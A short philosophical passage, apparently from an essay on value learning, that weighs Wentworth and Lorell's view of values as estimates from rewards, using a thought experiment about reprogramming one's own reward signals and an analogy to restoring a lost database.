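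Wentworth and Lorell's account avoids some of this, because it treats a person's present view of their values as only an estimate. Someone who is unsure whether they like escamoles has a reason to taste them, but no reason to take a drug that would make anything taste good. But this requires the person to distinguish evidence about their values from interference with that evidence. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagines someone who loses all their reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. This person can't learn anything about what they value from rewards they wrote themselves.

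One reply is that the situation is like that of a messaging company that loses its main database and restores it from a temporary copy. The database is still the normal source of the messages, even though the company had to rely on the copy this once. Likewise, the person could restore their old rewards from what they remember of their values. This works only if they had values to remember, so on this view a mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no particular reason to choose one set of rewards over another if it received the same device.
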